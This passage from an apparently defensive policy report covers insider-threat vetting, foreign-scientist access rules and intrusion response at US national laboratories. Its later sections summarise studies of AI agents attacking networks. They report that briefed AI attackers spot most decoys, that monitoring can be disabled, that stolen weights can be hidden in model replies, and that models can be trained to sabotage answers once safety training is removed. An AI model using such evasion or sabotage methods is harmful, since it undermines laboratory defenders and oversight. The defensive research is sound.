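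The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Chhabria found only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

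On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, with two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the additional fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities.

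In July Feith had cited the espionage conviction to Congress as a warning about insiders. The warning about weak controls still holds, but the case is no longer evidence that an American AI company employed a man who stole for a foreign state. The acquittal shows the centre that proving who would benefit can take years and may fail, so officers who wait for that proof before reducing someone's access will usually act too late.

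### From the first application to the last day

Screening before access should verify applicants' identities, degrees and employment history, and check for debts or foreign ties that a recruiter could exploit. At weapons laboratories, security clearances cover much of this for classified work. Many people who contribute to unclassified models have no clearance, so the centre needs a lighter check for anyone who can alter a model on its protected list.

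The next limit is to give people access only to the data they need. In the invented threat assessment of the alloy model, 52 people could reach the training data. If 20 of them only run simulations, the group can let them upload their own results without being able to open anyone else's. This doesn't require suspecting anyone, and it shortens the list of people an investigator would later have to interview.

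Rules on outside ties catch some dishonest people and protect many honest ones. DOE already forbids its employees and those of its contractors to join talent programmes sponsored by countries such as China and Russia. These programmes offer money or posts to scientists who bring their knowledge, and Ding applied for one in Shanghai. An employee can lie on a declaration or a travel report, but a provable lie is much easier to act on than a vague suspicion.

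**Monitoring.** Software can compare a person's behaviour with their own past behaviour and with that of colleagues in the same job. If an engineer normally opens 30 files a day and one night opens 900, somebody should ask why. The reason is often a deadline, a new project or a backup, so the person who asks needs to know how the group works.

Interviews are more useful after officers have gathered the records. Ding gave Google's investigator a plausible explanation and a signed promise, but a search of the previous 18 months of his account would have shown that the upload was one of many. Officers can still start by assuming there is an innocent explanation, because there usually is, but they should check the answer before closing the case.

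Supporting staff is the cheapest measure and probably the one that laboratories neglect most. If everyone who reports a message about relatives in China loses access the same week, the next scientist to get one will stay silent and may give in to the sender. The centre could promise that a prompt report counts in the employee's favour, move the person temporarily to less sensitive work at the same pay, and ask the FBI what it can do for the family. It should also help employees with debt, divorce and bitter disputes with managers before a recruiter can exploit these problems.

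Laboratories should take particular care when staff leave. Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. When staff give notice, the laboratory should review their recent downloads of protected files, collect their devices, close their accounts, and revoke the credentials of any AI agents they run. It should agree in writing which papers and code they may take, since scientists reasonably expect to keep their published work. It should also thank them, because a colleague who leaves angry may be easier to recruit.

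### Job applicants working for North Korea

North Korea places programmers in jobs at foreign companies under false names. A programmer, often living in China or Russia, applies for remote work with a stolen or borrowed American identity and gets through the video interview. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, where an accomplice connects it to the internet and installs remote-control software. The programmer then works through that laptop so that the connection seems to come from the United States.

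In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for running such a laptop farm. The scheme had placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Some of the workers also tried to get jobs at two federal agencies, mostly without success. Amazon's security chief said in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. That count probably includes some ordinary fraudsters, and it omits anyone Amazon failed to notice.

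Most of these workers want wages, which help pay for North Korea's weapons. But prosecutors said in June 2025 that people in one scheme had also accessed export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI equipment. A programmer with write access to a laboratory's code can do harm even if they took the job for the salary.

A national laboratory can defeat the basic trick by having new employees come to a badge office, show identity documents and collect their laptops in person. Its contractors are more vulnerable, because a small software supplier may hire somebody it has never met and give that person an account with access to the laboratory's systems. DOE could require in its contracts an in-person identity check for anyone who will change code or data on the protected list. If the supplier has no office nearby, another trusted organisation could do the check. The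 checks would require some travel and cause some delay, and they would not catch an American who takes the job under their own name and secretly passes the work to someone else.

### Ten insiders among 40,000 people

Even an extremely accurate test for insiders would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. In a hypothetical workforce of 40,000 that includes 10 insiders, a test that catches 99% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10 insiders and 400 innocent people.

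| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 399.9 | 39,590.1 | 39,990 |
| Total | 409.8 | 39,590.2 | 40,000 |

The test raises about 410 alarms, and the chance that any one of them is right is 9.9 ÷ 409.8, or 2.4%. The chance is this low because the base rate, the share of people tested who are insiders, is tiny. Even though the test catches 99% of insiders and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent people, most of the people it flags are innocent.

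DOE encountered this problem with the polygraph, or lie detector. After the Wen Ho Lee affair, Congress pushed the department to test many more employees, and DOE asked the National Academies of Sciences to review the evidence. Their 2003 report used a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the reviewers thought likely in practice. If examiners set it to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent employees failed, eight of the 10 spies would pass.

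An alarm should therefore lead only to a quick, quiet check of the records. Checking 410 alarms at three hours each would take 1,230 hours, which one officer could manage in a year. Fully investigating them at 200 hours each would take 82,000 hours, a year's work for about 45 officers, and the illustrative charter gives the centre 25.

A second check can sharply reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose an analyst asks whether an approved project explains the behaviour, and this check keeps 90% of the real insiders while clearing 95% of the innocent people. About nine insiders and 20 innocent people remain, so almost a third of those still flagged are insiders. This works only if the second check uses different evidence. If both checks respond to large downloads, an innocent engineer who downloads many files to meet a deadline will fail both.

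Limiting access to people who need it protects the files and also makes the alarms more accurate. If only 1,000 people can reach the protected assets, and four of the ten insiders are among them, using the first test alone on this group raises about 14 alarms, of which four are correct. The other six insiders go undetected, but they cannot open the most important files.

The person who first checks an alarm should see the behaviour and the employee's job, but not the employee's name or nationality, and should not tell the employee's manager. If a sensitive file is leaving at that moment, staff can stop the transfer without accusing anyone, which delays an innocent employee by an afternoon at most. Suspending the employee could damage a career, so it should require evidence beyond the alarm. Repeated alarms about the same behaviour should not count as new evidence, because a data engineer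 whose job is to move large files will set off the same alarm every month.

### Letting software do the vetting

Automated vetting is tempting because there are too few people to do it by hand. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reported that the Pentagon would use software to screen academics after an inspector general found two people overseeing 27,000 research awards. If those two had reviewed every award in one year, they would have had about eight minutes for each.

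The screening rules require officials to use judgement in assessing a researcher's outside funding and affiliations. Writing a paper with a scientist in China is not enough to refuse someone money. Experts warned Sternstein that AI may confuse the timing and nature of a partnership. Suppose a physicist left a Chinese university in 2014 and her last paper from there came out in 2016. Software that reads the address on the paper may date her tie to 2016, two years after it ended. Common names cause more errors, because one English spelling can stand for several Chinese names and thousands of people.

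Software can also miss a real spy who has published nothing suspicious. David Cattler, who ran the Pentagon's security clearance agency until September 2025, called such tools extremely useful for searching large datasets, but wanted human analysts to judge context and intent. Most of the evidence on errors is warnings like his, and nobody has published error rates for the Pentagon's system. Before using a similar tool, the centre should test it on old cases with known outcomes, and count false flags separately for people with Chinese names. Even a 1% rate of false flags would produce about 270 among 27,000 awards, which could still be more than two overseers can check carefully.

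Telling applicants which records led to a refusal would expose many mistakes with little effort. The physicist can prove in five minutes when she left her old job. Some sources have to stay secret, but there is no need to withhold a publication list.

### The dispute over foreign scientists

In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the Secretary of Energy to bar Chinese nationals from every national laboratory. They wrote that as many as 3,200 had received approval for access in recent years, not counting permanent residents, according to The Washington Times (2026). They were worried about the Genesis Mission and argued that vetting could not reliably reveal links to the Communist Party.

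The figures count different things. *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) includes a June letter with DOE data for fiscal year 2025, when Chinese nationals accounted for about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 employees. The first two add up to 3,200, which may be where the earlier number came from. The letter also mentions more than 5,000 physical and remote uses of the laboratories' shared instruments. One scientist could appear in several of these counts. None of them shows how many people reached sensitive work, a number the senators asked DOE to provide.

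Weapons laboratories already have stricter rules on admitting foreign citizens than the other national laboratories. An older rule, recorded in the U.S. Code's *Safeguards and Security Matters*, required citizens of countries on a sensitive list to pass a background review before entering non-public areas. In 2024 the Biden administration opposed a ban on Chinese and Russian citizens, saying that visitor screening already existed, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024). Congress passed a ban anyway. Since 15 April 2025, the law has barred citizens of a few countries, including China and Russia, from weapons-laboratory facilities that directly support NNSA's work. Exceptions require, among other things, a review that finds no hidden military or intelligence ties, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

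DOE's orders apply at the other laboratories. The laboratory records each foreign visitor's details, names a host, and has security, counter-intelligence and export-control specialists review requests that involve sensitive countries or subjects. A visitor who passes these checks can still work beside people who handle more sensitive files than the visitor does.

**The GATE Act.** Representative Pat Harrigan's bill, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 national laboratories as visitors or long-term "assignees". It would also end their existing access, including access to information, from the day it became law. Green-card holders and American citizens would be exempt. The definition of an assignee does not mention employees but seems broad enough to include them.

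The Secretary of Energy could waive the ban for an individual after consulting the head of DOE's counter-intelligence office and one of four senior FBI officials. The secretary would have to certify that the benefits outweighed the risks and explain each waiver to six congressional committees within 30 days. If DOE wanted to keep all 1,300 Chinese nationals on long assignments and each waiver took ten hours, the work would occupy about seven officers for a year. Those officers would have less time for people they had actual evidence about.

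Harrigan introduced the bill on 13 August 2026. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors and no later action. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) predicted broad support from both parties, but there is little sign of it so far. The Senate version dates from March 2025, and Lee's office says Democrats are blocking it in the energy committee, which Lee chairs.

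The senators' best argument is that a scientist may be entirely honest on arrival, then go home two years later and be unable to refuse questions from a security service. Screening before the visit cannot predict that. But a green-card holder with parents in Shanghai may face the same pressure, and the bill exempts green-card holders. The bill also would not cover many proven thieves. Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight secret hacking tools from his American employer, a defence contractor, and a Russian broker acquired them, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Chenguang Gong was sentenced to nearly four years in prison for stealing missile-detection technology (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). He was a citizen of both the United States and China, so the exemption would have covered him.

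Critics also point to the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. It was meant to pursue economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged many academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants. Sternstein writes that prosecutors dropped nearly all the charges against dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists. MIT Technology Review counted every kind of case in December 2021 and found that nearly 90% of all defendants were of Chinese heritage. It also found that about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, though many cases were still open.

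Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was the first academic to stand trial. The jury could not agree, and a judge then acquitted him, finding that confusing rules had led to his mistake and that he had not intended to deceive the government, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021). The department ended the initiative in 2022. The department's head of national security said he had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. In 2025 the judge in Ding's case said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

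John Yang, who leads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, told Moolenaar's committee that suspicion based on ethnicity harms security by driving talent away. He wanted restrictions to be based on specific evidence of conduct, with a fair process for the accused and no criminal charges for paperwork errors. The committee's senior Democrat said 38% of top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin.

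Surveys of scientists support the worry about talent. In a 2021 survey by the American Physical Society, nearly one in five of its American members had withdrawn from work with foreign colleagues, or been told to, because of security rules. In the following months, a team including the sociologist Yu Xie surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not leave.

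The two sides disagree partly about how many of the 3,200 Chinese nationals were spies, which nobody knows. Suppose five were. A complete ban would remove those five and 3,195 others, so it would be worthwhile only if one spy did more harm than 639 scientists did good. That is quite possible at a laboratory that designs warheads, but very hard to believe for a telescope project.

The centre should therefore restrict access to protected assets more tightly than access to laboratories. A visiting physicist could use an X-ray source without having an account on the machines that hold the alloy checkpoints. For harder cases, a 2023 proposal from the Senate Intelligence Committee offers a milder model than the GATE Act. *DOE Research Security Provisions on Table for Intelligence Policy Bill* (Ambrose, 2023) reports that DOE's counter-intelligence office would have screened every visitor from a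 sensitive country and recommended whether to admit them, and that the laboratory would have told Congress whether it followed the advice. Keeping records of this advice would also let the office compare it with what the visitors later did.

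## Detecting an intrusion and deciding how to respond

Some recruited staff will pass every check, and some stolen passwords will work. The centre therefore needs a procedure that runs from the first suspicious sign to a report on the damage. Civilian federal agencies have a general one in CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021). The playbooks exclude classified information and national security systems, so the weapons laboratories need separate instructions for their closed networks. If a foreign service may be behind an intrusion, the steps could be:

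1. An analyst checks whether the first sign has an innocent explanation.
2. Staff copy the evidence before anyone repairs anything.
3. The laboratory and the centre decide whether to expel the intruder or watch.
4. Staff shut the intruder out of every account and machine at the same time.
5. The laboratory tests its models and data before using them again.
6. Officers judge who was responsible and how good the evidence is.
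7. They report what the thief took and what the thief can do with it.

Work on the last two steps starts on the first day and may continue for months after the machines are running again.

### Signs specific to AI systems

Laboratories already look for logins from strange places and for new administrator accounts. AI systems give them a few more things to look for.

| Sign | Common innocent cause | First check |
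|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar account or program reads weight files | A backup, or a colleague testing an old checkpoint | Where did the data go? |
| A computing job belongs to no current project | A forgotten experiment | Who submitted it, and which files did it load? |
| The fingerprint of a training file has changed | Someone corrected an error | Does an offline copy differ, and who wrote the change? |
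| One user's questions cover a model's whole range, or keep returning to one sensitive subject | A screening study | Does the project leader know about it? |

Reads of weight files are probably the most useful sign of an intrusion, because few programs need to open them. The alloy group's training program reads a checkpoint only when it restarts after a crash. If another program reads 14 gigabytes of weights at two in the morning, theft is one of the few possible explanations. The same read would be weak evidence in a folder that 30 people use for testing.

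Defenders have to check the content of an AI server's replies as well as watch for large transfers to unknown addresses, because stolen data can leave inside ordinary-looking replies. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who already controls the server and hides the weights in the model's answers to fake accounts. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, found a similar method in use. They ran imitation AI servers on the open internet for eight weeks, and three sources sent them 601 requests carrying a program that searches for passwords. On a real server, the program would have returned the passwords in its reply, without opening a new connection.

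Intruders can also get in through training data. During a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, a malicious dataset ran code on the machine processing it. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into internal systems, according to Beardslee's *Episode II*. A data-loading job that starts searching for credentials needs attention within minutes.

Speed may reveal that an AI system is doing the intruder's work. In the Chinese campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, Anthropic's model made thousands of requests at the peak, often several a second, and sometimes invented credentials. Repeated attempts to log in to plausible accounts that have never existed are therefore a useful clue. But a laboratory's own agents also work fast and make mistakes, which is another reason to give each a separate identity.

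### Hunting for intruders

Threat hunting is the search for intruders who have not set off an alarm. A hunter starts with a guess, such as that somebody is using a stolen login to collect checkpoints. If the guess is right, the logs should contain reads of checkpoints by accounts that have never trained a model. The hunter searches the logs, looks for an explanation of each match, and turns the search into a permanent alarm if it proves useful. Finding nothing is weak evidence that there is no intruder if the logs go back only a month or the intruder could have edited them.

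Threat hunters can think of far more guesses than they have time to test. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a DOE laboratory in Washington state, has built an AI system called MERU that helps them choose. It links four public databases, which contain more than 330,000 known software flaws, about 1,000 types of weakness, over 500 attack patterns and over 250 entries based on real attacks, according to SIGNAL Media's *National Lab Makes Science and AI-Enabled Cybersecurity Move Faster*. Many links between the databases are missing, so MERU predicts them from the descriptions. Staff then add a private map of their own machines. An analyst can ask in plain English how an attacker might exploit a flaw on a particular server, and MERU returns a chain of likely steps.

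PNNL's *AI Effort Moves from Novelty to Front Lines* (March 2026) reports that early results are promising and that staff identify the most pressing threats faster, but PNNL gave no figures. It described MERU as part of the laboratory's operations, but Mahantesh Halappanavar, who led the research, told SIGNAL Media that the next step was "to actually deploy it in production" and use it regularly, so the system was probably still on trial. There is no public evidence that MERU has found an intruder. Because it maps software flaws, it will not help much against a scientist recruited as a spy.

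PNNL has a second tool, ALOHA, for reconstructing an attack after someone notices it. An analyst describes the attack in plain language, and Anthropic's Claude turns the description into detailed steps. Caldera, an open-source simulation program, runs the steps on a test network, and ALOHA adjusts them when one fails, according to Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense*. Anthropic reported that PNNL estimated this took three hours instead of several weeks in a test on a model water treatment plant.

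A successful simulation shows that a route was possible. To find out whether the intruder took it, the analyst has to compare the traces the simulation leaves with the real logs. The description of an intrusion is also sensitive, so a weapons laboratory would want to run the language model on its own machines.

### Decoys, false weights and marked data

A decoy is an account, file or machine that nobody has an honest reason to use, so any contact with it is suspicious. The laboratories have long known this method. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley, traced a 75-cent error in the accounts to an intruder using the machines without paying. Stoll watched him for months and invented files about a missile-defence network called SDInet. The files kept the intruder connected long enough for the telephone companies to trace the call to Hanover. He and his associates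 were selling what they found to the KGB.

A decoy account can be as simple as a username and password left in a configuration file. If a thief tries the password a month later from another country, the attempt reveals a machine the thief uses, even if nobody noticed the original break-in. *PHANTOM* (2026) warns that skilled attackers recognise generic decoys, so the names have to match those the laboratory uses.

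A false weight file needs a convincing name, size and location. The alloy group could put a 14-gigabyte file beside its checkpoints and name it after a model that does not exist. A file of random numbers would be enough to trigger an alarm when someone opened it, but a thief would discover the trick on first use. A real but mediocre model would waste more of the thief's time. Someone needs to keep a private list of these files, or a new colleague may build on one.

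Developers can also build the deception into genuine weights. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained eight public language models to behave normally unless someone removes their safety training, in which case they put critical errors into answers to dangerous questions. In the seven models that met his criteria, 51 to 90% of these answers contained an error judged to make the procedure fail. An attacker could still recover some correct answers by asking many times and combining the results. The method would not protect a stolen alloy model, because the errors appear only after safety training is removed and the thief could run the model unaltered.

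A laboratory can help identify who leaked a model by giving each partner a copy with a slightly different pattern in its weights, too faint to affect predictions. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* found such watermarks cheap and effective. However, the laboratory normally needs the stolen copy to read its watermark, and it is unlikely to get that copy if a foreign service runs it in a closed building.

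Marked data works in a similar way. *WiP* (2024) describes an experiment where students played bankers who could earn more by misusing loan applications. When 20% of the applications were fake, the fake ones exposed all the misuse. Fake simulations would damage the alloy model if anyone trained on them by mistake, so the group could instead vary the last, meaningless digits of the real values in each partner's copy. Some companies sell files that contact the defender when somebody opens them, but these may send nothing if the thief reads them offline.

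### Experiments with human and AI attackers

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the best experiment on people, in which 123 professional testers each spent a day attacking a copy of the same network. About half got a copy with only its 50 real machines, and the rest got one with 50 decoys added. In the second group, 52% of the commands that named a machine named a decoy. Thirteen people took valuable files from the network without decoys, compared with six from the network with them, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

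The decoys still worked on testers who had been warned that there might be deception. These testers attacked more decoys than the others, and touched the first one after 12 minutes on average instead of 21. Some seem to have gone looking for the deception. In a separate experiment, *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found that deception on the computers themselves prevented people from completing a theft.

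AI attackers have also fallen for decoys. In an early test reported in *Perry* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. Even if decoys had no effect, there would be about a 6% chance that both thefts occurred in the runs without them, so this test alone is weak evidence.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu et al., 2026) reports a larger test with stronger attackers. An AI system studied each web application in advance and planned fake pages and passwords for it. When an attacker touched one, a router sent all the attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real applications without this defence and five with it. Artex, the attack program that Chinese hackers used in October, broke into 20 of 40 without it and none with it, although only 31 of its defended runs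 were valid.

Artex's attack succeeded on the copy in about half of the defended runs, which lets counter-intelligence officers study a working attack without losing anything real. Artex also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, so its operators would have received false information. The defence has a gap before the attacker touches the first decoy, and outside the laboratory an attacker could start again from a new address.

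*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the effect of decoys from that of ordinary repairs. A small AI model stole the records in all 20 runs when a web page leaked a real key, and in none once the leak was closed. Replacing the leaked key with a decoy did not reduce thefts further, but it identified the attacker in 19 of 20 runs. In an earlier trial, decoys placed beside the leak failed completely because the model took the real key and ignored them. In another trial, a legitimate AI agent also touched a decoy, so a laboratory that uses agents should respond to a touched decoy with a short suspension that staff can easily reverse.

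The worst result for defenders comes from *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), which compared AI attackers that differed only in whether their instructions explained how to recognise common decoys. The attackers identified 19% of decoys without the explanation and 97% with it. Both groups received nearly the same clues, but only the second could interpret them. The researchers also found ways to disable one popular decoy without triggering its monitoring and to make another give false readings.

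The professional testers had received only a vague warning, which probably explains why they did worse than the informed AI attackers. A foreign service will give its agents a detailed warning. Laboratories should therefore fix their real weaknesses first, then build their own decoys, keep them secret and use them to notice intruders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similarly cautious view after trials with 121 organisations. The results were positive, but ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* mentions the risk of a false sense of security, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that organisations found it hard to measure the benefit.

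Decoys may also catch nothing for a long time. Hammouchi and Lenzini's servers received 24,192 requests, and nobody used a planted credential.

### Expel the intruder or watch

Counter-intelligence officers may want to leave an intruder in place for a while, to find other stolen accounts or a recruited employee. A simple rule is to keep watching only while what they expect to learn in a day is worth more than the chance of a loss that day multiplied by the harm it would cause.

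Suppose officers value what they learn on the first day at $300,000 and expect that value to halve every day. They estimate a 2% chance each day of a serious loss, which would cost $10 million. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Day's learning | Chance × cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $300,000 | 2% × $10 million = $200,000 | Watch |
| Day 2 | $150,000 | 2% × $10 million = $200,000 | Expel |
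| Day 1, if the true chance is 5% | $300,000 | 5% × $10 million = $500,000 | Expel |
| Day 4, with the intruder confined to a copy | $37,500 | 0.2% × $10 million = $20,000 | Watch |
| Day 1, near the weapons-simulation model | $300,000 | 0.1% × $1 billion = $1 million | Expel |

An error of three percentage points reverses the first decision, and nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. Defenders can more easily calculate the break-even point, which is 3% here ($300,000 ÷ $10 million), and ask whether anyone is confident that the true chance is lower. If nobody is, they should remove the intruder.

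The rule treats each day separately, although a costly day may lead to a valuable one. Pawlick, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats*, worked out the choice for an intruder who moves at random between real machines and decoys. While the intruder is in a decoy, the defender should watch until there is nothing left to learn. On a real machine, the defender should wait only if the information still to be gained is worth more than a threshold. In the simplest case, with decoys that cost nothing to run, the threshold is

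T × c ÷ (1 − p),

where T is the time the intruder spends on each machine, c is the expected loss per day on a real machine, and p is the share of machines that are real. If T is one day, c is $200,000 and 60% of the machines are real, the intruder will visit 2.5 real machines on average before reaching a decoy, counting the present one. Waiting then costs $500,000. The calculation assumes that the defender can see every move and that the intruder cannot recognise a decoy, which the results of Cordeiro and colleagues make doubtful.

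A daily estimate is also too slow for an intruder who uses a tool as fast as Artex. Officers should redo the estimate every hour and let software cut off the account if it approaches any file on a short list. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a decoy triggered an alert, and the system refused the attacker's next request about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging in, while another user kept working.

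Every period of watching a suspect should have an end time and a named person in charge, so that the suspect doesn't keep access by default, as Wen Ho Lee did.

### Working out who did it

American intelligence agencies rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high, depending on how good their sources are and how well they agree. As in a threat assessment, this rating is separate from the estimated probability, so officers should report both.

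Attack tools are usually poor evidence of who used them. Criminals and spies both use the password-hunting program Artex, for example. Hammouchi and Lenzini found two closely related versions of it, one coming from a Tunisian mobile network and the other from a German data centre. Those two sources and a third all identified their software to the server in the same unusual way. The researchers concluded that the sources shared a tool, but would not say that they shared an operator. Internet addresses are not much better evidence, because attackers change them often. CISA's playbooks recommend looking at patterns of behaviour, which change less often.

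Some clues help identify an intruder much more than others. Suppose that before looking at the evidence, officers give a 20% chance that Service X is responsible. If they find a tool that appears in 90% of Service X's intrusions and 60% of everyone else's, the chance rises to only 27%. If they instead find a server that appears in 30% of Service X's intrusions and 1% of everyone else's, the chance rises to 88%.

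A false flag is evidence that an attacker plants to incriminate someone else. If other attackers sometimes borrow that server, so that it appears in 5% of their intrusions, the 88% falls to 60%. In 2018, Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained false traces of a North Korean group. Analysts exposed the deception because one of the traces did not match the rest of the program.

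Evidence of what the thief did with the information is harder to fake than evidence from the malware. If a false alloy composition from a marked file turns up in a foreign laboratory's order for materials, officers have a strong lead. Such evidence may take years to appear, so they usually have to decide without it. The laboratory can close an account without knowing who is using it, and it can warn partners even when its confidence is low. Public accusations and sanctions require much stronger evidence.

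### Theft mistaken for preparation against nuclear systems

CSIS warned that officials might mistake the theft of a company's model for reconnaissance of nuclear systems, which may be the most dangerous mistake they could make about motive. Doubt about who was responsible often leads officials to respond mildly to an intrusion or ignore it. CSIS fears that this and other usual restraints on retaliation would be missing if nuclear work seemed to be the target.

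The record since 2020 offers little support for this fear. In April 2021, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats in response to both election interference and the SolarWinds campaign, which had reached two weapons laboratories. The breach of NNSA in 2025 led to no known retaliation. In a survey experiment that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to retaliate for cyberattacks than for other attacks with the same effects, although officials may react differently.

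The laboratories also do not control the launch of nuclear weapons. The theft of a warhead simulation would be serious, but it would not stop the United States from firing back, so officials would have no reason to act within minutes. The danger is greater where laboratory work involves command systems. CSIS notes that Sandia is developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control. If an intruder appeared there during a war scare, officials might well fear an attempt to stop them from detecting an attack.

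A dangerous misreading therefore seems unlikely in ordinary times and much more plausible in a crisis. CSIS adds that fear of a harsh response may deter some thieves, but only if they know where the nuclear work is. Laboratories can reduce the ambiguity by keeping companies' models on separate machines from nuclear data, so that the intruder's choice of machine is evidence of their aim. Venado at Los Alamos runs OpenAI's model for weapons research, so this separation is impossible there. The first report of an intrusion on Venado should separate what the intruder accessed from any guess about why, and give both the commercial and the nuclear explanations.

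### An invented 72-hour case

In this example, the alloy group is halfway through a training run, and partners are using a test version of the model made four days earlier. The model is on the centre's protected list, and the centre has the powers in the illustrative charter.

| Hour | Discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At 2.10 a.m. a researcher's account copies six checkpoints (84 gigabytes) to an outside server | An analyst telephones the duty officer and the centre, since the intruder may be reading email |
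| 1 | The account is still active | Staff copy the machine's memory, then its disk and the login records, and store the copies offline. DOE reports the incident to CISA |
| 3 | The account can change training data but cannot reach secrets | Staff move it to a copy of the folder with marked files in it. The centre asks to watch for up to 24 hours |
| 6 | A travel report shows that the researcher was on a flight at 2.10 a.m. | The centre informs the FBI, and a federal prosecutor advises on evidence |
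| 20 | The intruder searches for one alloy family, then tries a decoy password for a server that holds a company's model | Staff close the account, two others used from the same address, and all their jobs and AI agents at once. The centre tells the company |
| 28 | Logs show that the first false login was nine days ago | The group withdraws the test version and the 36 checkpoints saved since that login. Partners stop using their copies |
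| 48 | In one alloy family, 120 simulation files differ from an offline copy | The group restores the files. DOE briefs the intelligence committees and says that it does not yet know who was responsible |
| 72 | The copied evidence is intact | The centre issues a first damage report, with a confidence level for each finding |

The decision to watch at hour 3 is fairly easy because the intruder already has the checkpoints, and closing the account would not bring them back. Moving the intruder to a copy removes most of the remaining danger. By hour 20 the intruder is looking for a way to the company's model, and another hour of watching could do far more harm. To plan the expulsion, staff can use the web tool announced in CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025), which matches countermeasures to what an intruder has done.

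The prosecutor joins early because a court may ask who handled each copy of the evidence and whether it has changed. The researcher was on a flight at the time, which suggests that someone stole the password, although the researcher could have given it away. Officers therefore wait until the account is closed to interview the researcher, whom they treat as a probable victim.

Federal law would have allowed Congress to be briefed later than hour 48. Agencies have seven days to notify Congress once they have reason to conclude that a major incident has occurred, and the Secretary of Energy has 30 days to report a significant loss of nuclear defence intelligence. An early briefing prevents members from learning of the intrusion from a newspaper, but the first facts are often wrong. Officials should tell members this at the briefing, particularly if the intrusion was anywhere near nuclear work.

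In the first hour, a conscientious administrator may wipe the machine and reinstall everything. That removes the intruder's program, but it also erases the machine's memory, which may hold the only copy of that program and the keys it used. Automatic deletion of old logs can also destroy evidence, though more slowly, so staff should switch it off within that hour.

At hour 48, the group should restart training from the last checkpoint saved before the first false login, after checking that checkpoint against an offline record. The group will want to restore yesterday's backup instead, but the intruder had nine days to alter the files, and the backup could contain those changes. Neither a matching fingerprint nor a clean backdoor scan would rule that out. The group should also rerun a sample of simulations, in case the intruder got in before the first false login in the logs.

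Officers writing the damage report need to ask what the thief can now do, which American plans or weaknesses the thief has learned about, and what the laboratory must change as a result, rather than only count files. The loss of six checkpoints and 84 gigabytes is less serious than its size suggests, because the group was going to publish the finished model anyway. The 120 altered simulations matter more than the stolen weights, because they suggest that somebody wanted engineers to choose the wrong alloy. Partners therefore have to recheck any decision they based on the test version.

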